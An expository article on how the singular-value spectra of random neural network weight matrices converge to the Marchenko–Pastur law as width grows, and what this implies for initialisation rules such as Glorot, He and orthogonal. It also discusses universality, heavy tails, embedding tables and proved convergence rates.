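# Random weight matrices at large width: whether their spectra converge, and what that means for neural network initialisation

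## Weight matrices, singular values and the choice of initial weights

Random matrix theory studies matrices with random entries, especially how their eigenvalues behave as the matrices grow. Van Peski (2021), in *Random Matrix Theory and the Semicircle Law*, traces the field to the physicist Eugene Wigner, who studied the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei in the 1950s. The exact operator was too difficult to analyse, so Wigner replaced it with a large random symmetric matrix. Neural networks are a newer source of large random matrices. Initialisation is the choice of random starting values for a network's weight matrices before training. How these matrices stretch or shrink a signal strongly affects whether the network starts to learn.

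### What a layer does

The simplest neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers, x, by a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, which gives a list of m weighted sums, h = Wx. It then applies a fixed activation function to each sum separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Without an activation function, the whole chain would be equivalent to a single matrix, since a product of matrices is also a matrix. Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each sum, but it usually starts at zero and plays little part in what follows.

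A layer's fan-in, n, is the number of inputs to each sum, and its fan-out, m, is the number of sums that each input feeds. Width is the number of units in a layer, so a square layer (m = n) has width n. Depth, L, is the number of layers. The aspect ratio of the weight matrix is γ = m/n. In a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, the fan-in is the number of pixels under the filter times the number of input channels.

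Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the network's error. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) explains that if all the weights in a fully connected network start at the same value, their gradients are also identical, so the units stay identical and the network cannot learn. Random initial weights make the units differ, and the remaining choice is how to draw them.

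### Singular values

The 2 by 2 matrix W with rows (0, 2) and (½, 0) sends the vector (0, 1) to (2, 0), doubling its length, and the vector (1, 0) to (0, ½), halving its length. The factors 2 and ½ are the singular values of W. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors along them. In symbols, W = UΞVᵀ, so W applies a rotation or reflection Vᵀ, then stretches along the axes by the diagonal entries of Ξ, then applies another rotation or reflection U.

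An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The matrix above sends (2, 1) to itself and (2, −1) to (−2, 1), so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, even though it doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another. Eigenvalues are well suited to describing what happens when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. Applying this one twice, for example, returns every vector to where it began. A network of the kind above applies a different matrix at each layer, so the singular values matter there. Singular values also exist for rectangular matrices, which have no eigenvalues, and they are the same for W as for Wᵀ, the matrix that carries gradients backwards during training.

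The squares of W's singular values are the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix WWᵀ (with some extra zeros if W has more rows than columns). In the example, WWᵀ has 4 and ¼ on its diagonal. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, work with the companion matrix WᵀW because it is symmetric, and random matrix theory is easier for symmetric matrices.

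The singular values of a random weight matrix can differ from the magnitudes of its eigenvalues, even when the matrix is large. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, compare two kinds of n × n matrix. The first has independent Gaussian (normally distributed) entries of variance 1/n, and when n is large its eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 in the complex plane. The second is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), whose eigenvalues all lie on the circle of radius 1. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so its singular values are all exactly 1, while those of the Gaussian matrix remain spread out however large n becomes.

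### What it means for a spectrum to converge

A 1000 by 1000 matrix has a thousand singular values, and the empirical spectral distribution is a way of handling them together. It gives each singular value of one actual matrix the same weight. For a matrix with k = min(m, n) singular values s₁, …, s_k, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, write it as

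μ = (1/k) Σᵢ δ(sᵢ),

where δ(s) stands for one unit of weight placed at the point s. A histogram of the singular values is a coarse picture of the same thing. Other authors do this with the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, and squaring or taking roots translates between the two.

As a matrix grows with its aspect ratio held constant, its singular value distribution converges weakly if the share of singular values in any interval approaches the share that the limiting distribution assigns to that interval. (The condition need not hold for intervals that end on a point with positive weight in the limit.) Weak convergence does not constrain individual singular values, which matters in practice. One singular value out of a thousand carries only a thousandth of the weight, so a single value could stay at 50 at every width while all the others lie between 0 and 2, and the limiting distribution would be the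 same without it.

The distribution of singular values, averaged over many random matrices, can converge to a limit that individual matrices don't approach. Suppose a program flips a coin and returns a matrix whose singular values are all 1 for heads and all 2 for tails. At every size, the averaged distribution has half its weight at 1 and half at 2, but each matrix has all its singular values at one or the other. The theorems about random weights exclude such cases, and Van Peski's proof for symmetric random matrices follows the usual pattern. It uses the moments of the empirical distribution (the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue, and so on). Van Peski first shows that each moment, averaged over draws, tends to the matching moment of the limit, and then that its variance from draw to draw tends to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation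 by the variance, the probability that a single draw's moment differs from the limiting moment by more than any fixed margin goes to zero.

The first moment of WWᵀ can serve as a check. In a square layer of width n, it is the mean squared singular value, or the sum of all squared entries divided by n. If the entries are independent Gaussians with variance σ_w²/n, this moment has mean σ_w² and standard deviation √2σ_w²/n across draws, which is 0.14% of the mean at width 1000.

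For Gaussian weights the full theorem is stronger. The version in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) covers the whole distribution and gives almost sure convergence, meaning that with probability 1 the spectra of a growing sequence of matrices approach one fixed distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. This is the form that matters in practice, because an engineer trains a network from a single random draw of the weights, not from an average over draws.

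### Why the variance is of order 1/n

The standard initialisation rules predate most of this theory's use in deep learning, and they rest on a shorter argument about a single layer. Measure the size of a signal by its mean square, q = (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ². Let the weights be independent, with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n. Then

hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

E[hᵢ²] = Σⱼ E[Wᵢⱼ²] xⱼ²

E[hᵢ²] = n · (σ_w²/n) · q = σ_w² q.

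The second line holds because the cross terms, which multiply two different weights, average to zero. The n terms of the sum cancel the 1/n in the variance, so with σ_w² = 1 the mean square of h equals that of x at any width. If the variance were 1 at every width, a layer with a thousand inputs would multiply the mean square by a thousand. The result is an average over draws of W, but a wide layer stays close to it. With Gaussian weights, the mean square over the m outputs has a relative standard deviation of √(2/m) across draws, about 4.5% for a thousand outputs.

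The right variance also depends on the activation function. ReLU sets the negative half of the sums to zero, which halves their mean square because h is symmetric around zero. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) therefore doubles the variance to 2/n. Gradients pass backward through Wᵀ, so each sum has m terms instead of n, and the variance ought to be 1/m. A layer with unequal fan-in and fan-out cannot satisfy both the forward and backward conditions. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010), which assumes activations that are close to linear around zero, uses the compromise 2/(n + m). He et al. show that either condition is enough for ReLU networks. If the signal keeps its scale in one direction, its scale in the other changes only by a ratio of the widths at the network's two ends, which does not build up with depth.

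Saxe and colleagues proposed the third common rule, a random orthogonal matrix times a gain g. They had found that deep linear networks (networks without activation functions) took longer to learn handwritten digits as depth grew if their initial weights were independent with the norm-preserving variance. The learning time did not depend on depth if the initial weights were orthogonal.

| Rule | How the weights arise | Variance of one entry | Value of σ_w² | Intended for |
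|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glorot (also "Xavier") | independent, normal or uniform | 2/(n + m) | 2/(1 + γ), so 1 in a square layer | activations nearly linear around zero, such as tanh |
| He (also "Kaiming") | independent, normal or uniform | 2/n | 2 | ReLU |
| He, for leaky ReLU with slope a | independent, normal or uniform | 2/((1 + a²)n) | 2/(1 + a²) | leaky ReLU |
| Scaled orthogonal | g times a random orthogonal matrix | g²/n in a square layer | g² | linear layers with g = 1, ReLU with g = √2 |

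The entries of an orthogonal matrix are not independent, because its rows must be perpendicular. Their variance follows from each row having length 1 before scaling. Programmers rarely write these formulas out, since the common libraries supply them. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019) lists all three rules, with a recommended gain for each activation function (√2 for ReLU, 5/3 for tanh). It also describes a switch between fan-in, which preserves the forward signal, and fan-out, which preserves the gradients.

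The constant in the variance matters more in deeper networks because its effect compounds across layers. If each layer multiplies the signal by β, L layers multiply it by β^L. With variance 1/n and ReLU, the mean square halves at every layer, leaving about a billionth of it after 30 layers. When He and colleagues trained a 30-layer image classifier, it converged with variance 2/n and stalled completely with 1/n. At 22 layers both versions converged, though the 2/n version began improving earlier, and at 14 layers the final error rates were almost the same, at 33.82% and 33.90%. They also calculated that the older practice of using a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer makes the gradient reaching the second layer of a network with ten convolutional layers about 17,000 times too small. The choice of variance therefore decides whether a deep plain network trains, but on this evidence it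 has little effect on the network's final accuracy.

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) points out a weakness that these derivations share. The variances are averages over random draws and may not describe a single network. This hardly matters in one wide layer, as the 4.5% figure suggests, but it does matter in deep and narrow networks. Kogler and colleagues proved for leaky ReLU that the He rule preserves the mean square exactly, while the signal in a typical narrow network still decays with depth.

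### What current models use

Initialisation in large language models follows the 1/n scaling more often than it uses the same constants. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.5/√d, where d is the width of the model, with a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations. That is σ_w² = 0.25 for a square matrix, and it matches the scale of DeepSeek-V3, whose standard deviation is 0.006 at width 7168. The baseline models in *ArchSpace* (2026) start from √(2/(5d)), or σ_w² = 0.4, and the matrices that write a block's output back into the network start smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of blocks. The recipe inherited from GPT-2, which *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes as its baseline, uses a base standard deviation of 0.02 whatever the size of the layer. This amounts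 to σ_w² = 0.4 at a fan-in of 1000 and 2.9 at 7168.

Values this far from 1 would make a deep plain chain untrainable. Language models can still be trained because they contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signal, and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and so give the signal a path around every matrix. Some researchers deliberately depart from the 1/n rule. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) sets the standard deviation to a power of the fan-in, for which the standard exponent is −1/2. More negative exponents lowered the pretraining loss, though the advantage faded as the models grew.

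Changing σ_w² multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so the shape of the spectrum stays the same. The variance argument fixes only the mean squared singular value, and the effect of the spread in the singular values can be seen even in Glorot and Bengio's own measurements. They tracked the average singular value of the layer-to-layer Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of one layer's output with respect to its input) in tanh networks with a thousand units per layer. The average was around 0.8 under their rule, which was meant to keep the signal size constant, and 0.5 under the older heuristic, with a variance of 1/(3n). For square layers without an activation function, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives 0.85 and 0.49. Even when the mean squared singular value is 1, the average is below 1 because the singular values are spread out.

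For which weight distributions, if any, does that spread settle into a fixed shape as the width grows? How fast does it do so, and is a layer of a few hundred or a few thousand units already close? What could we conclude from that shape about the choice of initial weights, given that a network multiplies many such matrices together and training changes them all? Random matrices also appear in explanations of trained networks. For instance, the forum post *addendum basic facts about language models during training* compares language models with sums and products of Gaussian distributions to illustrate how a residual network starts out. Can such a toy model support conclusions about trained networks of every architecture?

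## The distribution that one random weight matrix approaches

When the weights of a layer are independent, with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, the distribution of its singular values approaches a fixed shape as the layer grows. The shape depends only on the aspect ratio γ = m/n, and σ_w sets its scale. Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved this in 1967.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The law concerns the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which are the squared singular values of W. As m and n grow with γ held constant, their empirical distribution approaches the one with density

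ρ(x) = √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πγσ_w² x) for x between λ₋ and λ₊,

λ₋ = σ_w²(1 − √γ)², λ₊ = σ_w²(1 + √γ)²,

and zero outside that interval. If γ is greater than 1, W has more rows than columns, at least m − n of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ are zero, and the law has an extra weight of 1 − 1/γ at the point 0. Fleermann and Kirsch (2022), in *Proof Methods in Random Matrix Theory*, give the law in this form for σ_w = 1. Its mean is σ_w² and its variance is γσ_w⁴, so the eigenvalues bunch together when a layer has many more inputs than outputs.

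A rough argument explains the bunching. Each diagonal entry of WWᵀ is the squared length of a row of W, a sum of n small terms that stays close to σ_w². Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different rows, which has mean zero and standard deviation σ_w²/√n. WWᵀ is therefore σ_w² times the identity plus a symmetric m by m matrix of small random errors. By Wigner's semicircle law, the eigenvalues of this error matrix run from about −2√γ σ_w² to 2√γ σ_w². The exact edges of the limiting spectrum of WWᵀ are σ_w²(1 ± 2√γ + γ), so the estimate is nearly right for small γ. Each error vanishes as n grows, but the number of errors also grows, and with γ fixed their combined effect on the spectrum stays the same size.

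Taking square roots gives the singular values themselves, whose bulk runs from σ_w|1 − √γ| to σ_w(1 + √γ).

### Square layers

For a square layer the lower edge is zero, and the singular values s have density

f(s) = √(4σ_w² − s²) / (πσ_w²) for s between 0 and 2σ_w.

The graph is a quarter of a circle when the axes are suitably scaled, so Bordenave and Chafaï call this the quarter-circular law in *Around the Circular Law* (2011).

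In a layer of width 1024 with weights of variance 1/1024, the singular values fill the interval from 0 to 2. Integrating the density shows that about 61% of them, or 624, are below 1. About 65 are below 0.1, and about 14 are above 1.9. The layer preserves the mean square of a typical signal, as the variance argument implies, but it shrinks most directions and stretches the rest. Increasing the width does not bring the layer closer to a rotation, whose singular values all equal 1.

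The eigenvalues of the same matrix W follow the circular law, which spreads them evenly over the disc of radius σ_w in the complex plane. When σ_w = 1, the largest singular value is about 2, while the largest eigenvalue magnitude is about 1. The singular values and the eigenvalue magnitudes have the same product, |det W|, so their average logarithms are equal, and both approach −1/2 as the width grows. The geometric mean of the singular values therefore approaches e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, although their mean square is 1.

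### Layers of other shapes

The table gives the range of the bulk for four layers under two initialisation rules. The third column uses variance 1/n (σ_w = 1), and the fourth uses the Glorot rule.

| Layer | γ | Singular values, variance 1/n | Singular values, Glorot | Share of input directions sent to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 inputs, 1024 outputs | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | none |
| 4096 inputs, 1024 outputs | 1/4 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.63 to 1.90 | 3/4 |
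| 1024 inputs, 4096 outputs | 4 | 1 to 3 | 0.63 to 1.90 | none |
| 3 by 3 convolution, 256 channels in and out | 1/9 | 0.67 to 1.33 | 0.67 to 1.33 | 8/9 |

The He rule for ReLU doubles the variance in the third column, which multiplies each range by √2. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) gives the upper edge for a general variance g/N as √g(1 + √c), where c is the paper's aspect ratio.

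The layer from 4096 to 1024 has singular values centred near 1, yet it halves the length of a typical input. Its output depends on only 1024 of the 4096 independent input directions, so about three quarters of a random input's squared length is lost. The layer from 1024 to 4096 loses no directions and doubles the length. Both results agree with the earlier calculation of the mean square per coordinate, since an output with four times as many coordinates of the same typical size is twice as long. The Glorot rule gives both layers the same weight variance because its formula is symmetric in m and n.

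For the convolution, the table uses the 256 by 2304 matrix that acts on one patch of the image.

### Why an embedding table has no fixed limit

The theorem, as stated in *Neural Spectral Capacity* (Zhu, Zhao and Lu, 2026), requires both the ratio of the matrix's dimensions and the larger dimension times the variance of an entry to stay fixed while the smaller dimension grows. The hidden layers of a network meet both conditions if the designer widens them all in proportion and uses variance 1/n. An embedding table gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary its own vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. It usually fails the first condition, because d grows as the model gets wider while the vocabulary stays the same size.

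Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the entries have variance 1/50,000. At width 1024 the singular values lie between 0.86 and 1.14, at width 4096 between 0.71 and 1.29, and at width 16,384 between 0.43 and 1.57. The spread would be greatest at width 50,000, where the table becomes square and the range is 0 to 2. Beyond that, the singular values would grow in proportion to √d, and their spread would shrink relative to their size. A different variance would rescale these ranges, but the shape would still change with width. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) plots the same change for random matrices with one side fixed at 4000. As the other side grows from 4000 to 16,000, the interval for the eigenvalues narrows from 0–4 to 0.25–2.25.

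Each of those histograms still follows the Marchenko–Pastur curve for its own aspect ratio, because both sides of the matrix are large. But the histogram at one width can't be extrapolated to another. An output layer with a small, fixed number of outputs is a more extreme case. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses the fact that with the output dimension fixed and the standard scaling, the largest singular value of the output matrix tends to 1 as the width grows. The other singular values also tend to 1, because a few random rows with many entries are almost perpendicular and have almost equal norms, so the limiting distribution is a single point at 1.

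### Counting walks

One proof of the law uses the method of moments and needs little more than counting. Van Peski's proof for symmetric matrices, described in section 1, uses the same method. Fleermann and Kirsch give the full proof for weight matrices of any shape. We take σ_w = 1.

The k-th moment of the empirical distribution is the average of the k-th powers of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. It equals the sum of the diagonal entries of (WWᵀ)ᵏ, divided by m. Multiplying out gives a sum over row indices i₁, …, i_k and column indices j₁, …, j_k of products of 2k weights:

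W(i₁,j₁) W(i₂,j₁) W(i₂,j₂) W(i₃,j₂) … W(i_k,j_k) W(i₁,j_k).

We can draw each row and each column as a point, and each weight W(i,j) as a line between row i and column j. Each product is then a closed walk of 2k steps, from row i₁ to column j₁, then to row i₂, and so on back to row i₁.

We then average over random draws of W. If a walk uses some line exactly once, its product contains a weight that is independent of all the others and has mean zero, so the average is zero. Each remaining walk uses every one of its lines at least twice, so it has at most k different lines and, because it is connected, at most k + 1 points.

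A weight is of order 1/√n, so a product of 2k weights is of order n^(−k). The number of walks that visit v different points grows like n^v. After division by m, these walks contribute a total of order n^(v−1−k), which stays finite for v = k + 1 and vanishes as n grows for smaller v. The walks that contribute in the limit therefore form trees (connected figures without loops) and cross each line exactly twice, once in each direction. The average product of the weights along such a walk is exactly n^(−k), the product of k variances.

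The last step is to count the shapes that a walk around a tree can have. With one line there is one shape, and with two lines there are two, because the walk can either visit two columns from the same starting row or go through one column to a second row and return the same way. Three lines give five shapes and four lines give fourteen. The moments of a large square matrix are therefore the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on. According to *Path counting and random matrix theory*, these numbers first appeared in random matrix theory in Wigner's 1955 paper on symmetric matrices.

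For other shapes of layer, each new row in the tree can be any of m rows, and each new column any of n columns. A tree with r + 1 rows and k − r columns contributes m^(r+1) n^(k−r)/(m nᵏ), which is γʳ. Fleermann and Kirsch count the trees of each kind and obtain the k-th moment

Σᵣ γʳ/(r+1) · C(k,r) · C(k−1,r), with r running from 0 to k − 1,

where C(k,r) is the number of ways to choose r things from k. The first four moments are 1, 1 + γ, 1 + 3γ + γ², and 1 + 6γ + 6γ² + γ³. Setting γ = 1 recovers 1, 2, 5, 14. *Universality results for largest eigenvalues of some sample covariance matrix ensembles* (2007) credits Jonsson with proving that these coefficients, the Narayana numbers, give the moments of the Marchenko–Pastur law.

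*Continuous random variables* (2026) recovers the distribution from its moments, the Catalan numbers, by using them as the coefficients of a power series, summing the series, and applying a standard inversion formula. The result is the Marchenko–Pastur density at γ = 1, which is √(4/x − 1)/(2π) on the interval from 0 to 4. No other distribution has the same moments, because moments determine any distribution confined to a bounded interval.

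As in Van Peski's proof, the second step bounds the variance of each moment, which involves pairs of walks. Pairs with no line in common are independent and contribute nothing, while pairs that share a line visit fewer points between them, so the variance is of order 1/n². Because the sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many matrices in a growing sequence differ from the limit by more than any fixed margin.

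Marchenko and Pastur took another route, as *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) notes. They studied the Stieltjes transform g(z), the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ, at complex numbers z. With σ_w = 1, its limit solves a quadratic equation:

γz g² + (z + γ − 1) g + 1 = 0.

The expression under the square root in the solution is (z − λ₊)(z − λ₋), which for real z is negative exactly when z lies between the two edges. There g has an imaginary part, and dividing it by π gives the density. The moment proof shows why only the variance of the weights matters, and the quadratic shows why the bulk has sharp edges and a square-root shape near them.

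### How little the theorem assumes

Fleermann and Kirsch assume independent entries with mean zero, equal variance and bounded moments of every order. The entries need not have the same distribution. Berlyand and colleagues state the law for identically distributed entries with a finite fourth moment. Bordenave and Chafaï need only a finite variance, again for identically distributed entries, and put no condition on the mean.

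A truncation argument closes most of the gap between these versions. It sets every entry above a high threshold in absolute value to zero. If the variance is finite, the removed part has a small mean square. By the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, the sum of the squared shifts in the singular values is at most the sum of the squared changes in the entries, so the histogram of singular values barely changes. The truncated matrix has bounded entries and therefore finite moments of every order. The fourth moment matters for the largest singular value but not for the bulk.

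The circular law took much longer to prove at the same level of generality. Tao and Vu (2008) trace the conjecture to the 1950s in *From the Littlewood-Offord Problem to the Circular Law*. Mehta proved it for complex Gaussian entries in the 1960s, using an exact formula by Ginibre, and Edelman later proved it for real Gaussian entries. Girko proposed a general approach, which Bai used to prove the law for continuous distributions with a bounded sixth moment. Several groups then lowered the requirement to a moment just above the second, before Tao and Vu showed that a finite second moment was enough.

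An example in Bordenave and Chafaï shows why convergence was harder to prove for eigenvalues than for singular values. An n by n matrix with ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has all its eigenvalues equal to 0. Changing the bottom left entry to a positive number κ moves all n eigenvalues to a circle of radius κ^(1/n), which is about 0.98 when n = 1000 and κ = 10⁻¹⁰. The singular values barely change, since 999 of them stay at 1 and the other goes from 0 to κ. A tiny change to a general matrix can therefore move its eigenvalues a long way, and the proof has to rule this out for random matrices. Tao and Vu do this using the singular values of W − zI for complex numbers z.

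### Gaussian, uniform or truncated normal

The moment proof also explains universality, because it discards all but the tree-shaped walks. Every weight in a remaining walk occurs exactly twice, so the walk's contribution depends only on the variance of the weight distribution. Tao and Vu compare universality to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent terms look normal whatever the distribution of the terms.

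At large but finite width, the distribution of the entries has only a small effect on the second moment of a square matrix. The average of this moment over draws is exactly 2 + (κ₄ − 2)/n, where κ₄ is the average fourth power of an entry divided by the square of its variance. κ₄ is 3 for a Gaussian, 1.8 for a uniform distribution, and 1 for entries that take only the values ±a. At width 1024 the average second moments are 2.0010, 1.9998 and 1.9990, respectively. Bordenave and Chafaï plot the singular values of one matrix of size 1000 with Gaussian entries and another with entries ±1, and both histograms follow the quarter circle.

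Normal and uniform initialisers thus give the same limiting bulk if their variances are equal. Truncating a normal distribution, however, lowers its variance. A cut at two standard deviations lowers the variance by 23% and every singular value by 12%, unless the library compensates. A cut at three standard deviations, as in the Arcee Trinity recipe, lowers the variance by less than 3%.

Universality also makes the initial spectrum predictable from a layer's shape and variance alone. Zhu and colleagues use this to score network designs without creating any weights. For each weight matrix, they sum ln(1 + s²) over the singular values s, using the Marchenko–Pastur law in place of the actual spectrum. For a square layer with σ_w = 1, the formula gives 0.580 per singular value, or about 594 at width 1024. The prediction was within 0.4% of the value from an actual matrix when the smaller dimension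 was 128. Zhu and colleagues report the same law for the Glorot, He and truncated normal schemes, and leave embedding tables out of the score because their size depends on the vocabulary.

### What changes the law

If the variance does not shrink like 1/n, the spectrum keeps its shape but its scale changes with width. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.02, as in the recipe inherited from GPT-2, the upper edge of a square layer is 0.04√n, which is 1.28 at width 1024, 2.56 at 4096 and 5.12 at 16,384. If the standard deviation shrinks faster than 1/√n, the whole spectrum shrinks towards zero. In either case, dividing the matrix by its standard deviation times √n restores the limit.

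If all entries have the same non-zero mean μ, the matrix is the sum of a mean-zero random matrix and a constant matrix. The constant matrix has rank one, and its only non-zero singular value is μ√(mn). Adding a rank-one matrix changes the number of singular values above any threshold by at most one, so the limiting distribution stays the same, though one singular value can leave the bulk. Tao, Vu and Krishnapur (2008) prove the corresponding result for the circular law in *Random Matrices*.

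That single value can matter more to a network than all the others. Suppose a programmer draws the weights of a square layer uniformly between 0 and a positive number, with variance 1/n. Their mean is √3 times their standard deviation, so the constant part of the matrix has singular value √(3n), about 55 at width 1024. The other singular values stay between 0 and about 2. The layer stretches inputs 55-fold along the direction in which all entries of the input are equal. The outputs of a ReLU layer always have a large component in that direction because none of them are negative. The large singular value does not affect the limiting distribution, as in section 1's example of a single value that stays at 50.

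When the means differ from entry to entry, the bulk can change. Tao and colleagues plot the eigenvalues of 5000 by 5000 random matrices after adding a diagonal matrix with one value in the first half of its diagonal and another in the second. The eigenvalues no longer fill a disc, but the shape they fill is the same for Gaussian and ±1 entries, because universality still holds when any fixed matrix of moderate norm is added.

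**Infinite variance.** Entries have infinite variance if their tails are heavy enough that the chance of an entry exceeding t in size falls like t^(−α), with α between 0 and 2. Dividing the matrix by √n then doesn't stop its spectrum from growing with n, and the right factor is n^(1/α). *The Spectrum of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* (Ben Arous and Guionnet, 2007) proved that the rescaled spectrum of a symmetric matrix has a limit that depends only on α. *Spectral measure of heavy tailed band and covariance random matrices* (Belinschi, Dembo and Guionnet, 2008) extended the result to matrices of the form WWᵀ, and hence to singular values.

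This limit has no upper edge. According to Bordenave and Chafaï, the share of singular values above t falls like t^(−α), as it does for the entries, and the limit approaches the quarter circle as α approaches 2. For example, when α = 1, the largest of the million entries in a matrix of size 1000 is typically around a million. After division by 1000, it alone produces a singular value of about 1000 or more. Each row also has about ten entries above 0.1 after the rescaling, and the rest are negligible, so the matrix acts like a sparse network of strong connections, whereas in the finite-variance case every entry contributes a little.

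None of the initialisation rules in section 1 uses such a distribution, so at initialisation this limit is mainly useful for marking the boundary of the theory. Trained weight matrices can also have heavy-tailed spectra, but these tails can come from correlations between the weights, even if no single weight is extreme.

**Dependent entries.** The moment proof needs independence to cancel the walks that use a line only once. How much dependence the law allows varies with the pattern of dependence. Campbell and O'Rourke (2020) recall in *Spectrum of Heavy-Tailed Elliptic Random Matrices* that if each entry of a square matrix is correlated with its mirror image across the diagonal, the eigenvalues fill an ellipse. In the extreme case of a symmetric matrix, the ellipse collapses to the interval from −2 to 2, and the eigenvalues follow Wigner's semicircle. The singular values are the absolute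 values of these eigenvalues, so they still follow the quarter circle.

Repeated entries have a larger effect. In a Toeplitz matrix every diagonal holds a single repeated value, so a matrix of size 1000 contains 1999 random numbers instead of a million. Such matrices have their own limiting distribution. *Limiting eigenvalue distribution of heavy-tailed Toeplitz matrices* (2023) proves that when the repeated values also have infinite variance, the limit is random, so two large matrices generated the same way have visibly different spectra, as in the coin-flip example of section 1. Convolutional layers in neural networks also repeat entries, because a convolution applies one filter at every position. The Marchenko–Pastur law holds for the matrix that acts on a single patch, as in the table above, but not for the much larger matrix that maps the whole image to the whole output.

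**Orthogonal matrices.** The singular values of a scaled orthogonal matrix are all equal, so their distribution has no spread at any width. This can't be seen from a single entry, because with a gain of 1 an entry has the same variance as under Gaussian initialisation, and in a large matrix its distribution is also close to normal.

The difference comes from weak correlations among groups of four entries. In the second moment of WWᵀ, the tree-shaped walks still contribute 2. But the products W(i,j) W(i′,j) W(i′,j′) W(i,j′) of four different entries, which average to zero for independent weights, now average about −1/n³. There are about n⁴ such products, so together they contribute −1 after division by n. The second moment is therefore 1 instead of the 2 for independent weights, and every higher moment is also 1.

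## How close a matrix of finite width comes to the limit

The bulk of the spectrum is already close to the Marchenko–Pastur law in a layer of a few hundred units. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n usual for random samples. Individual values at the edges fluctuate on other scales, which the next section covers.

### The distance between a spectrum and the law

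The usual measure is the Kolmogorov distance. Let F(x) be the share of a matrix's singular values that are at most x, and G(x) the share that the limiting distribution assigns to the same range. The distance is the largest gap between them,

D = supₓ |F(x) − G(x)|.

If D is 0.01 for a square layer of width 1000, the number of singular values below any threshold is within 10 of the prediction. Squaring the singular values keeps their order, so D is the same for the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. For a single square matrix, D is at least 1/(2n), because F rises in steps of 1/n while G is continuous, so no theorem about single matrices can give a rate better than 1/n.

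For comparison, D averages about 0.87/√n for n independent draws from G. At n = 1024 that is 0.027, a miscount of about 28 values at the worst threshold.

### The proved rates

The early bounds were much weaker than 1/n. Götze and Tikhomirov (2007), in *The rate of convergence of spectra of sample covariance matrices*, credit Bai with n^(−1/4) for aspect ratios away from 1. For square layers the best bound at the time was n^(−1/8), and a layer must become 256 times as wide to halve that bound. Square layers were harder because the eigenvalue density of WWᵀ is infinite at zero. Götze and Tikhomirov worked instead with the singular values, giving each a random sign. The limiting density is then bounded, and for a square layer it is Wigner's semicircle. They obtained n^(−1/2) for all shapes.

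| Year | Order of the distance | What the theorem compares with the law | Main condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | n^(−1/2) | F averaged over draws | finite fourth moment |
| 2007 | n^(−1/2) | one draw (D averaged over draws) | finite twelfth moment |
| 2011 | 1/n times a power of ln n | one draw, with high probability | chance of an entry beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^κ), for some κ > 0 |
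| 2014 | 1/n | F averaged over draws | finite eighth moment |

The last two rows come from *On the Rate of Convergence to the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (Götze and Tikhomirov, 2011) and *Rate of Convergence of the Expected Spectral Distribution Function* (Götze and Tikhomirov, 2014). All the theorems also assume independent entries with mean zero and equal variance. Normal, uniform and truncated normal initialisers satisfy every condition in the table.

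All three papers use the Stieltjes transform g(z) from section 2. At z = x + iv, the imaginary part of g is the average of v/((λ − x)² + v²) over the eigenvalues λ, which is in effect a histogram smoothed with a window of width v. If this smoothed histogram agrees with its limit, the distributions can differ by little more than v, so the proofs need to control g for v as small as possible. They compare the matrix with a copy that lacks one row, which gives an approximate version of the quadratic equation for g, and then bound the error. The smallest window for which this worked was of order n^(−1/2) in 2007, 1/n times logarithms in 2011, and a constant times 1/n in 2014, which is about the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues.

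These theorems give the order of the distance D, but no useful bound on it at practical widths. The 2011 bound contains at least the fourth power of ln n, divided by n. At n = 1024 that is about 2300/1024, which is more than 2, and D can never exceed 1. Actual numbers require exact calculation or simulation.

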